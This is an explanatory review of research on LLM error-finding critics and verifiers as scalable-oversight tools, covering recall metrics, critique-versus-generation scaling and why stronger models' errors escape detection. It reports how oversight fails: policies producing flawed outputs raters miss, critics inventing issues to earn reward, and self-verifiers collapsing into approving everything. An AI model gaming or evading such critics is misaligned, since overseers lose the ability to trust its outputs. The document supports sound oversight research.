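# Can Error-Finding Critics Keep Pace with Stronger Language Models?

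## What does an error-finding critic do, and what would keeping pace mean?

An error-finding critic is a language model that reads another model's output, such as a summary, a proof or a piece of code, and reports in words what is wrong with it and where. Researchers call the model under review the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, or sometimes the generator. The current approach dates to two OpenAI papers, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024).

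OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's code worked out the file's full path and tested whether it started with "/safedir". CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic, highlighted that line and commented that the test is insecure because a user could get around it with a symlink (a file that points to another location) or a similarly named directory. For instance, a file in /safedir-old would pass. CriticGPT also recommended a more secure test.

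A critic differs from a bare verifier in that it does error localization, which means naming the line, step or passage at fault. A bare verifier judges an output (or each of its steps) right or wrong and may give no reason. Someone told only that a piece of code is insecure still has to find the flaw, whereas someone given the line and the reason only has to decide whether the reason is correct.

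One of the two main uses of critiques is to help human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer, so training can reward an answer whose flaws the raters overlooked. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warns that models may learn to produce outputs that look good but contain errors people systematically miss. A critic points out such errors to the rater, which makes it a tool for scalable oversight, the general name for methods of supervising AI outputs that people cannot reliably judge unaided.

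The other use is to supply the training signal directly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a mathematical proof without a reference solution, list the problems it found, and then score the proof. A proof scored 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic was sound but it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. They used that score as the reward for the model writing the proofs, so a person didn't have to read each one.

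The two uses call for different critic designs. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's automated code reviewer. They let it miss some real bugs to keep false complaints rare, because developers stop reading a reviewer that makes too many. For checks during training, they instead try to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if the verifier is over-sensitive. They advise against using one verifier for both jobs. Measuring a critic's performance therefore requires at least two numbers, one for the mistakes it catches and one for its false complaints.

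### Counting what a critic catches

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong. A critic flags 21 of the wrong answers and also flags 7 of the 70 correct ones. Four quantities follow:

- Error recall is the share of wrong outputs that the critic flags: 21 of 30, or 70%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags: 7 of 70, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors: 21 of 28, or 75%, if every flag on a wrong answer names something truly wrong.
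- Escaped errors are the errors it misses, as a share of all outputs: 9 of 100, or 9%.

The rate of escaped errors is the policy's error rate, *e*, times the critic's miss rate. If the critic's error recall is *r*, this equals *e* × (1 − *r*).

Much of the literature uses other names, which are easy to mix up. Like many other papers, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats "correct" as the positive class. The true positive rate (TPR) is then the chance that a verifier accepts a correct answer, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The critic above would have a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%.

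| Term used here | What it counts | Name when "correct" is the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| Error recall | Wrong outputs that the critic flags | True negative rate (TNR) |
| Miss rate | Wrong outputs that it lets through | False positive rate, or 1 − TNR |
| False alarm rate | Correct outputs that it flags | False negative rate, or 1 − TPR |

When Shao and colleagues complain of high "false-positive rates", they mean that models accept bad proofs, which is a failure of error recall rather than a matter of false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues instead treat a bug as the positive case, so their "recall" already means error recall.

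Many benchmarks combine both rates into one score. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, and balanced F1, their harmonic mean, which is low when either rate is low. A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of zero, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and its balanced F1 is zero. The open model Llama 3.3 70B showed a similar gap when the task was to name the first wrong step in solutions to olympiad problems, scoring 49.4 on balanced accuracy and 2.5 on balanced F1. Where researchers report error recall separately, it is a better measure of whether critics are keeping pace.

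Recall also depends on what counts as catching an error. In the same benchmark, GPT-5 reached a balanced F1 of 89.5 when it only had to judge whether a whole solution was correct, and 69.7 when it had to identify the first wrong step. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 85.5 to 52.5. Both models date from 2025, but newer ones show a similar drop. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55.1% when its reasons and the location it gave for the error also had to agree with the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore did not match the experts' account of what was wrong.

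A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. That may be good enough for a filter that only discards bad outputs, but it is nearly useless to a human rater, who may go looking for a problem that does not exist. Training can even encourage it. Shao and colleagues noticed that a critic rewarded only for accurate scores could earn the full reward while inventing the issues it listed, so they added meta-verification, a further check on whether the reported errors are real.

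Even locating an error requires a convention. Kong and colleagues had their experts read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first mistake, because model-written proofs often contain small, repairable mistakes before the one that invalidates the argument. Some errors also have no single location. McAleese and colleagues caution that real bugs can spread over many lines of a program, a case they did not investigate.

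### Three senses of keeping pace

"Do critics keep pace?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ.

In the *fixed-critic sense*, keeping pace means that the same critic keeps catching the same share of errors as the policy improves. This matters to anyone who uses a frozen critic, which is trained once and then left unchanged while the policy continues to train. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) points out that a policy's ways of failing change as it learns, so a static critic can end up fitted to an earlier version of the policy.

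In the *scaling sense*, the critic can improve too. Each new policy gets a new critic built from a model of the same generation, and critics keep pace if the new critic's recall on the new policy's outputs is no lower than the old critic's recall on the old policy's outputs. Saunders and colleagues meant something like this when they wrote that a model's ability to critique "keeps up" with its ability to give convincing answers. OpenAI's code reviewer fits this sense because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so upgrading that model upgrades both the writer and the reviewer.

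In the *escaped-errors sense*, which reflects the user's point of view, a critic keeps pace if no more errors get through than before, regardless of whether the critic or the policy is responsible.

Some invented figures show how much these can differ. In this example, someone fixes every error the critic flags without introducing new ones, so the user sees only the errors the critic missed.

| Policy's error rate | Critic's error recall | Escaped errors |
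|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 9% |
| 10% | 70% | 3% |
| 10% | 30% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 9.5% |

The policy that is wrong 30% of the time, checked by a critic with 70% recall, leaves the user with undetected errors 9% of the time. If its successor makes a third as many errors and the critic's recall stays the same, that rate falls to 3%. If recall drops to 30%, the critic has clearly failed in the fixed-critic sense, but the user is still a little better off than before, at 7%. The user breaks even at 10% recall and is slightly worse off at 5%, even though the new policy makes far fewer errors. In general, if a new policy makes *k* times fewer errors, the critic's miss rate can be up to *k* times higher before the user is worse off.

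Critics can keep pace in the scaling sense while falling behind in another sense, or the reverse. Suppose the old critic's catch rate falls to 30% on the new policy's outputs, while a new critic built from the stronger model catches 70% of the errors. The fixed critic has fallen behind, but critics as a class have not, and only 3% of outputs contain an escaped error. If the new critic instead catches 50%, critics have fallen behind in the scaling sense too, but the share of outputs with an escaped error is 5%, still well below where it started.

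The escaped-errors sense is therefore the one users should care about, but it is a poor test of critics. Once the policy is wrong less than 9% of the time, the user in this example would see fewer errors even without a critic than they did at the start. A falling count of escaped errors can thus hide a critic's failure, which is a problem if the policy later meets a harder kind of task and its error rate rises again.

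A percentage also leaves out volume and severity. If escaped errors fall from 9% to 7% of outputs while outputs grow from 1,000 to 10,000 a day, the number of escaped errors rises from 90 a day to 700. Volume is already a large part of the difficulty of verifying code. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the 2025 post, Trębacz describes the aim of scalable oversight as human ability to verify code growing as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Users may also be worse off despite a better percentage if the remaining errors are mostly security holes and the ones eliminated were mostly typos.

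### Why critics might stay ahead, and why they might not

One reason to expect critics to keep pace is that checking is easier than producing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call a model's advantage at checking over producing the generation-verification gap and sort it into kinds. The computational kind is the clearest. In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, a solver has to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a long formula at once, while a critic can reject a bad solution by pointing to one clause that fails. With facts, picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it. The gap can also be aesthetic, since many readers can recognize great prose that they could never write. If most tasks are like this, a critic about as capable as the policy has the easier job and should be able to keep finding its errors.

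Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Finding a file that matches a given hash is far harder than checking a proposed file, but computing a file's hash may be no harder than checking that the hash is correct. They also doubt that every hard question can be broken down into questions that are easier to evaluate. For example, a plan for climate change raises economic questions, whose answers may depend on climate forecasts.

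The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* illustrates the optimistic argument that "evaluation is easier than generation" with a model that points out possible bugs in a large codebase, so a person only has to decide whether each one is real. This is a good reason to think the person's job gets easier, but it does not show that the critic's job is easy. The critic still has to find the bug, and whether critics keep pace depends on that search.

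The opposite expectation starts from a question in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023): if a model can correct its answer, why did it not give the correct answer in the first place? On this view, a model avoids the flaws it understands, so the flaws that remain are ones it does not understand, and a critic of the same ability will miss them too.

This argument is strongest for self-critique, where a model reviews its own outputs or those of a copy. It is weaker when the critic has something the policy lacked, such as different training, a chance to run the code, or more time. It also assumes that a model uses everything it knows while writing, which a single quick attempt may not allow. Trębacz and colleagues argue that searching a finished solution for a flaw usually takes far less computation than searching for a correct solution.

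The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the policy has already used up the advantage of checking. Saunders and colleagues observe that the gap between producing and judging answers depends partly on computation. If many answers are drawn and only those the model itself judges best are kept, the policy's performance rises until the gap closes. A policy that works this way, or that learned from a critic's verdicts, has already removed many of the errors that such a check can find. Even if checking were easier than producing on every task, the critic would face only the remaining errors, and to find those it needs an advantage that the policy has not yet absorbed. Shao and colleagues tried to create one with more computation, by running the verifier many times on new proofs that were hard to judge and training it further on the results.

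## Does critique ability grow as fast as generation ability?

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues ran the first direct test of this question by fine-tuning five pretrained models of increasing strength both to answer questions and to criticize answers. Each model learned the two tasks together, so when criticizing it should be able to recognize any mistake it could recognize when answering. The team used only supervised learning, in which a model imitates human examples. The models had different pretraining data, which made their sizes hard to compare, so the team ranked them by how well they predicted the human-written examples.

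The main task was topic-based summarization, where a model reads a passage and summarizes the parts about one topic. In one example, the passage describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and it ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, it should mention that the setting is a video game.

They also built four synthetic tasks for which a program could check both the answers and the critiques:

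| Task | What the answer contains | What a critique has to name |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | True-or-false values that should satisfy a formula | A clause that the values fail to satisfy |
| Alphabetize | A list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order |
| RACE | Answers to multiple-choice questions about a text | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer |

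### Better critics, harder answers

Stronger models' summaries were harder to fault. Raters found no flaw in more than 30% of the strongest models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. The remaining flaws were also harder to point out. When the models critiqued one another's summaries, a given critic tended to do worse on the stronger models' work, even among summaries in which a rater had found a flaw, so critics fell behind in the fixed-critic sense.

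Critics kept up as models got larger. Larger models' critiques of their own summaries were helpful more often than smaller models' critiques of theirs, so critique ability improved faster than the summaries became harder to critique.

The measure behind this result is close to error recall, but the critic must also name the flaw. It doesn't count false alarms, because the models had to write a critique of every answer, including perfect ones. Even the best model's critiques were helpful much less often than human ones. The training data contained more critiques of larger models' outputs, which may have given the larger models a small advantage when they critiqued their own outputs, though Saunders and colleagues thought this effect was minimal.

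The synthetic tasks showed similar but less consistent trends. The team saw no strong reason to think the improvement with scale was fundamental, and they did not know whether it would hold if they trained both the policy and the critic with reinforcement learning.

A related experiment tested whether models could use their own critiques to rewrite their answers. Large models improved their summaries by rewriting them, but small models did not. Critiques helped more than a plain request for a better answer only when the model wrote eight of them and used the one it rated most helpful. Giving the model eight attempts at the plain request worked about as well, and possibly better. Larger models could evidently use criticism, but it is less clear that writing it was worth the extra computation.

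### Noticing a flaw and naming it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. To measure the difference, Saunders and colleagues defined three quantities, each of which is the quality of an answer:

- **G**, for generation, is the average quality of a single answer from the policy.
- **D**, for discrimination, starts from *N* answers to the same question. The model scores how likely each one is to contain a flaw, and the experimenters keep the answer with the lowest score. D is the average quality of the answers they keep.
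- **C**, for critique, also starts from *N* answers, but the model writes a critique of each. A human decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. The experimenters keep the answer with the least severe critique, and an invalid critique counts as the least severe of all. C is the average quality of the answers they keep.

The main results use *N* = 2. Suppose a policy writes two summaries and only the second omits an important event. A discriminator ranks the pair correctly if it gives the second summary a higher flaw score, even if the score doesn't reflect the omission. To get the same result through C, the model has to write a critique that convinces a human that something is missing.

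One way to measure quality is to compare the chosen answer with an ordinary answer from the same policy. Choosing at random wins 50% of these comparisons, with ties counting as half a win, and a perfect choice between two answers wins 75%. This measure has an advantage over the accuracy with which a model spots flawed answers, because accuracy partly reflects the mix of good and bad answers, and stronger policies write fewer flawed ones. A discriminator could also achieve high accuracy just by recognizing hard questions, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

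The discriminator-critique gap is D minus C. A positive gap means that choosing answers by the model's unexplained score gives better results than choosing them by the flaws it can state. On summaries, the gap was positive and stayed roughly constant from the weakest model to the strongest. It was also positive on 3-SAT, but negative on addition, alphabetizing and RACE. On most of the synthetic tasks the gap may have shrunk as models grew, while on RACE it increased. D and C were both consistently higher than G, except where a model could not do the task at all.

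The negative gaps, which seem to show a model explaining flaws it cannot detect, probably arise because C is measured with outside help and D is not. A model can guess at a flaw and leave the human, or the checking program on synthetic tasks, to reject bad guesses. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps would disappear if a model had to judge its own critiques, but they did not test this. The positive gap on summaries is more striking because C was lower than D even with a human checking the critiques.

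Generating more critiques closed only part of the gap. When the human saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, C rose but still seemed to fall short of D. In another test, the model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones using its own score for its most helpful critique. Its accuracy rose as it wrote more critiques, but levelled off below the accuracy of its direct flaw score.

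Larger models got better at both detecting flaws and naming them, but the gap between the two abilities stayed constant. This is discouraging for a critic that has to point out flaws, because a human rater who relies on its critiques would miss some flaws that the model had, in a sense, detected.

It is debatable how much knowledge the model has in these cases. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that a discriminator might score a summary by recognizing the style of a particular human writer whose summaries tend to have flaws. The score would be useful, but there would be no hidden explanation to extract. Some judgements may also be hard for anyone to explain. People can tell a cat from a dog at a glance, for instance, but would struggle to say exactly why a photo of a cat does not show a dog.

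The comparison between C and G also matters for training. If a policy can write good answers but the critic cannot explain what is wrong with worse ones, a reward based on critiques will not discourage the worse answers. C was higher than G, which is reassuring, at least on these tasks and without heavy training against the critic.

Critics may also have an advantage over discriminators where human labels are poor. If no programmer knows about a common security hole, a discriminator trained on programmers' verdicts would learn to approve code that contains it. A critic could still describe the hole, and a programmer who read the description might be able to confirm it.

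For the same reason, using humans as ground truth weakens the result on summaries. Humans provided the verdicts that trained the discriminator, checked the critiques, and judged the chosen answers. If raters systematically overlook some kind of flaw, the discriminator will learn to overlook it too, and will score well for agreeing with them. A critique that exposes the flaw could even lower C, because it would lead to rejecting an answer that other raters consider perfect.

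Raters overlooked flaws, since they found about 50% more when they could read model-written critiques. They also agreed on only about three quarters of comparisons. Some of the "over 30%" of summaries without a findable flaw were therefore probably flawed, and the scores on summaries with a known flaw leave out the errors that people find hardest to see. The synthetic tasks avoid this problem, but the gap on those tasks had no consistent sign or trend.

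### Two benchmarks called CriticBench

The next studies covered more models but used less demanding tests of the critic. Two of them introduced benchmarks, both called CriticBench, that scored only whether the critic correctly judged an answer right or wrong, not whether it found the error.

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could tell correct answers from convincing wrong ones, paired so that guessing would score about 50%. The answers came from Google's PaLM-2 models and covered maths word problems, programming exercises and questions that invite popular misconceptions. On the maths problems and the misconception questions, pretrained models of medium size or smaller did little better than guessing, and only the largest PaLM-2 did clearly better. On the programming exercises, even that model scored only 54%.

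Self-critique improved with model size on maths but stayed near chance on the misconception questions. Luo and colleagues suggested that a model can catch an arithmetic slip when it checks its answer, but a false belief that produced a wrong answer will also lead the model to misjudge it. The larger models were generally good at judging the smaller models' answers, which tended to contain more obvious errors.

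*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 15 datasets and found a roughly linear relation between generation and critique. The two abilities rose at nearly the same rate, although the models' training had focused mainly on generation. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, answered 74% of questions correctly and scored 86 on critique, while Llama 2 7B answered 32% correctly and scored 41. The similar rates are not strong evidence of equal progress, because generation is measured as the percentage of correct answers and critique as an F1 score, which combines precision and error recall.

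Some models were far from the line. Phi-2, a small model trained heavily on textbook-like material, answered 45% of questions correctly but scored 26 on critique, while Vicuna 33B answered slightly fewer questions correctly and scored 52. When models had to analyse the answer before judging it, Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically to critique, scored 65 and GPT-3.5 scored 51. GPT-3.5 rose to 70 when it only had to give a verdict, so the prompt also mattered a lot.

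The results also varied by task. Models were better at critique than at generation in maths and programming, but worse at it on tasks that depend on small details, such as counting the objects in a list. Lin and colleagues also found that stronger models critiqued weaker ones better than weaker models critiqued stronger ones. However, a few weaker models judged a stronger model's answers nearly as well as the stronger model did itself, or better.

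Newer benchmarks show a similarly loose connection between answering and critiquing in models that work with images or sound. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) found that critique accuracy rose with size within a model series such as Google's Gemma 3, and that models below about 30 billion parameters were generally weak critics. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot faulty steps in reasoning about audio, the two abilities also tended to rise together. But Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was fairly good at answering and much weaker as a critic, while two small Gemma models were competitive critics despite more moderate answering performance. A model's score on ordinary questions is therefore a poor predictor of how well it critiques.

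### How the gap changes with pretraining compute

Benchmarks with a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a model's ability to judge answers keeps up as its own answers improve. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this by having each model filter its own answers. The model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged each one, and the team discarded those with low scores. The paper defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 60% of all the answers are right and 65% of the remaining ones are, the gap is 5 percentage points.

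A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point by checking its answers, however well it checks them. The researchers therefore also defined a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question, the largest possible gain is 40 points, so a gain of 5 points gives a relative gap of 12.5%.

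The study covered open models from 2023 and 2024 in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. It used base models, which are pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. The table shows the results for Qwen 1.5 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. For these results, the models reasoned briefly about each answer and then scored it from 1 to 10. Answers scoring 8 or more passed the filter.

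| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before filtering | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The relative gap rises with model size, apart from a dip at 7 billion parameters, while the absolute gap barely changes after the first few models. Song and colleagues proposed that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute, with a different slope for each model family. Each doubling of compute would then add about the same amount to a family's relative gap.

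The relative gap can rise even if error recall does not. Suppose a verifier catches half of all wrong answers and rejects a tenth of the correct ones, and all questions are equally hard. If the policy is right 20% of the time, filtering raises its accuracy to 31%, a relative gap of 14%. If the policy is right 80% of the time, filtering with the same verifier raises its accuracy to 88%, and the relative gap almost triples to 39%.

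The Qwen results are therefore compatible with recall that rose somewhat or held steady. Holding steady would still count as keeping pace in the scaling sense, since each model was judging its own, presumably subtler, errors. The results do rule out that checking collapsed to guesswork as the models improved. The gains are still small, since even the largest Qwen 1.5 model removed only about 15% of the possible error by this measure. Every model also gave its own answers a perfect 10 more often than any other score.

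A poor self-checking result can also come from the way the model is asked to check. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 lost up to 5.6 points of accuracy when the team filtered by the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct", without any reasoning. It gained 1.7 points when it reasoned first and then gave a score.

To separate the two roles, Song and colleagues also had models check one another's answers. Stronger verifiers produced larger gaps for a given policy, while stronger policies produced smaller gaps for a given verifier, which the team attributed to errors that were harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that checks by GPT-4o helped weak-to-medium policies most. This matches the 2022 result on summaries, that a critic can keep up with a policy if it improves too but falls behind if it is frozen.

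The gap also shrinks when a model is trained on answers it has checked and approved. Song and colleagues did this repeatedly with Qwen 1.5 models. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. On a harder set of maths problems, this took four rounds.

Meanwhile, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers became less varied, and it became less likely to get at least one right answer in many attempts. The same happened with a stronger model as the verifier, because on some questions the policy settled on wrong answers that the verifier approved. It did not happen when the team used the true answers to filter. These experiments support the worry that the advantage of checking can be lost as the policy trains, and suggest that this can happen quickly.

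### Tasks where checking gives no advantage

On some tasks the filter made almost no difference. Song and colleagues tested Qwen 2 models on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Accuracy rose from 7% for the smallest model to 41% for the largest, but the gap stayed below one point for all of them. They reasoned that a model either learned a fact during training or did not, so looking at its answer again adds little information.

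Most models could not improve their results on small four-by-four sudoku puzzles by checking their own solutions. This was surprising because solving a large sudoku is much harder than checking one, so the gap between generation and verification should be wide. Qwen 2 with 7 billion parameters solved 2% and gained nothing. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 9%, and filtering added 17 points, roughly tripling its accuracy. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also gained, but Llama 3 at the same size did not. Song and colleagues suspected that the pretraining data contained plenty of checked maths but little checked sudoku. A model can therefore be unable to check solutions that are easy to check in principle.

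Later work complicates the finding on facts. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. After each pass through the training data, they tested whether a model could state the fact and whether it could tell the true version from a false one. All the models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. With enough repetition the gap usually closed, but training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models' ability to state the original facts declined faster than their ability to verify them.

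Davidson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, two commercial model families much newer than those in the earlier studies. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown proposed scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. The models eventually became reliable at both recalling and checking stock index prices, which many sources repeat, but never did for lottery numbers, which few sources repeat. The gap between recalling and checking did not close when the models reasoned for longer, and it was wider in the smaller models distilled from larger ones.

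The source of the wrong answers may partly explain why the two studies differ. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false statements, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers. A model already judges its own wrong answers plausible, so it should have more trouble rejecting them. Being good at recognizing facts may therefore help a model check other people's claims without helping it much to check its own.

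Generation can also get ahead of verification. Davidson and colleagues taught models a fact, then changed the answer throughout the training text. The models gave the new answer when asked directly, but still accepted the old one as correct too. As a critic, such a model would miss outdated claims that it would no longer make itself. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed traces of this with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position the week before or after.

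### What reinforcement learning changes

Song and colleagues found their trend in base models, but it often did not hold in versions trained to follow instructions. It was absent in the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, though it did appear in Llama 2's three chat models, a small sample. One possible reason it often disappears is that later training already partly closes the gap. Llama 3.1's fine-tuning, for example, included a stage of self-improvement.

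*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) more directly addresses the doubt that Saunders and colleagues raised about reinforcement learning. As training made a model better at solving problems, its ability to judge its own solutions did not improve to match. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues as evidence that self-verification does not naturally improve with model size or stronger generation. These findings are less encouraging than those from base models. If they hold more widely, critics will need their own training to keep up with better policies.

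Such training seems to work, and in the same paper, learning to verify also made models better at solving problems. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports a similar effect in competitive programming. A model trained only to write solutions levelled off at an accuracy of about 0.33, using around 70,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer. A model that first practised verifying solutions reached about 0.38 with a similar number of tokens. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) trains a model to solve problems and judge its own solutions at the same time. A rule-based checker with access to the correct answers provides the training signal for both.

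This transfer has a drawback for anyone who relies on the critic. The policy also learns to avoid the errors that the critic can spot, so its answers improve but the critic's recall may not.

Other experiments use the model's own verdicts as the reward, and larger models tend to benefit more. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models by having them compare pairs of their own answers in areas such as fiction, where no program can check the result. After training, a 0.6-billion-parameter model beat its original version in 54.6% of comparisons, and a 14-billion-parameter model did so in 75.2%. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found that self-checking during training helped models of 4 and 8 billion parameters more than models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion, which improved on two maths tests but got slightly worse on two other tests.

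These results fit the idea that larger models are better judges of their own work, but the evidence is indirect because it measures how much the answers improved. Larger models may learn more from the same quality of feedback. The models are also tiny by current standards.

Using a model's own verdicts as its reward can also destroy its ability to check answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes always-yes collapse, in which the verifier approves almost every answer whether or not it meets the requirements. When one model plays both roles, it can earn more reward by writing better answers or by becoming more lenient, and the training objective does not distinguish the two. Error recall can then fall towards zero while the reward rises. A test on a fixed set of answers may not reveal the problem, because the verifier has to be accurate on the answers the current policy writes.

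## Are stronger models' errors harder to find, and why?

In both the 2022 work on summaries and the later cross-checks on maths problems, a given critic did worse when it reviewed a stronger model's output. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues tested this in more detail with 15 models, each of which wrote answers and judged the answers of all 15. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All 15 are well behind the models of late 2026.

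The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks: eight in maths, one in college-level knowledge and three in reasoning in ordinary language. Every problem had a known answer, which the team used for marking but hid from the verifiers. A verifier read the problem and a solution, wrote an explanation, then gave its verdict.

Each model answered each problem 64 times. The verifiers checked eight of those answers, four right and four wrong when the model had produced enough of each. Without this balance, a verifier that accepts most answers could look accurate just because a strong model is usually right.

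Verifiers tended to accept strong models' answers whether or not they were correct. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the incorrect solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The share of errors caught fell in the same way in all three subject areas and for nearly all the verifiers. Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of correct answers, and the rate approached 100% for answers from the strongest models.

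In this example the miss rate rises from 32% to 83%, a factor of 2.6. With the same critic, replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-32B therefore reduces the total number of missed errors only if Qwen3-32B makes less than about 39% as many errors as Llama-3.1-8B.

The example may overstate the effect of strength, because the verifier and the stronger policy both come from Alibaba's Qwen line. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that verifiers accept more wrong answers when the policy's solutions resemble their own. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, since verifiers from other companies also caught fewer of the strong models' errors.

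### Are the problems harder, or the errors?

Problem difficulty alone might explain this result. A strong model gets easy problems right, so most of its wrong answers are to hard problems, where errors might be harder to find whichever model made them.

To control for this, Zhou and colleagues compared the 15 models only on problems that every model got wrong at least once. For each problem, they drew one wrong answer per model at random. They then calculated recall and averaged the results of eight such draws. The fall from 68% to 17% comes from this comparison, so a different mix of problems cannot explain it.

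The same study also tested the effect of difficulty separately, sorting problems into four equal groups by how often the models solved them on average. Error recall showed no consistent trend across the groups. Difficulty mostly affected how well verifiers recognized correct answers. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they often rejected a correct answer because it differed from their own wrong one. Among GPT-4o's false alarms on hard problems, 39.1% contained a solving mistake of this kind.

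The objection fails in its simple form. However, the matched comparison covers only problems that even the strongest model sometimes gets wrong, so it doesn't show how well critics catch errors on problems that only weak models get wrong.

It also gives extra weight to any problem with a wrong answer key. A strong model that solves such a problem counts as failing, and a verifier that approves the solution counts as missing an error. These problems easily pass the filter because every model that solves them appears to be wrong. The team took care to recognize correct answers in unusual formats, but this doesn't fix a wrong key. Wrong keys could exaggerate the fall in recall, though they would have to be very common to account for most of a 51-point drop.

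### Mistakes that hold together

Zhou and colleagues think strong models' errors are harder to find because the rest of the solution is consistent with them. Their example problem asks for the probability that two people get an even sum when each picks a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Both people pick an odd prime in 25 of the 36 possible cases, and both pick 2 in one case, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

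Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and stated that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum. It then added the probabilities of all the cases, including that one, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the solution and worked out the correct answer.

GPT-4o's solution missed the case where both people pick 2. It contained no other mistakes and arrived at 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B approved the solution, repeating GPT-4o's claim that both numbers must be odd. The verifier had solved the problem itself when checking Llama's solution, but this time it followed GPT-4o's reasoning.

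To see whether this was typical, the team had GPT-4.1-mini check nearly 99,000 wrong answers for three kinds of surface error: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and a missing final answer. The share of wrong answers with such an error fell as the policies got stronger.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. GPT-4.1-mini was also acting as a critic, so if strong models' errors are harder to notice, it may have undercounted them too. Telling it that every answer was wrong, and asking about one kind of error at a time, should have reduced this problem. The trend also doesn't show that surface errors made the weak models' wrong answers easier to detect. A more direct test would compare recall across policies using only wrong answers with no surface errors.

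Weak models' answers may also be easier to reject because they contain more errors. Suppose a critic has a 30% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, and rejects an answer if it notices at least one. It will reject 76% of answers with four errors but 30% of answers with one, even though each error is equally hard to find.

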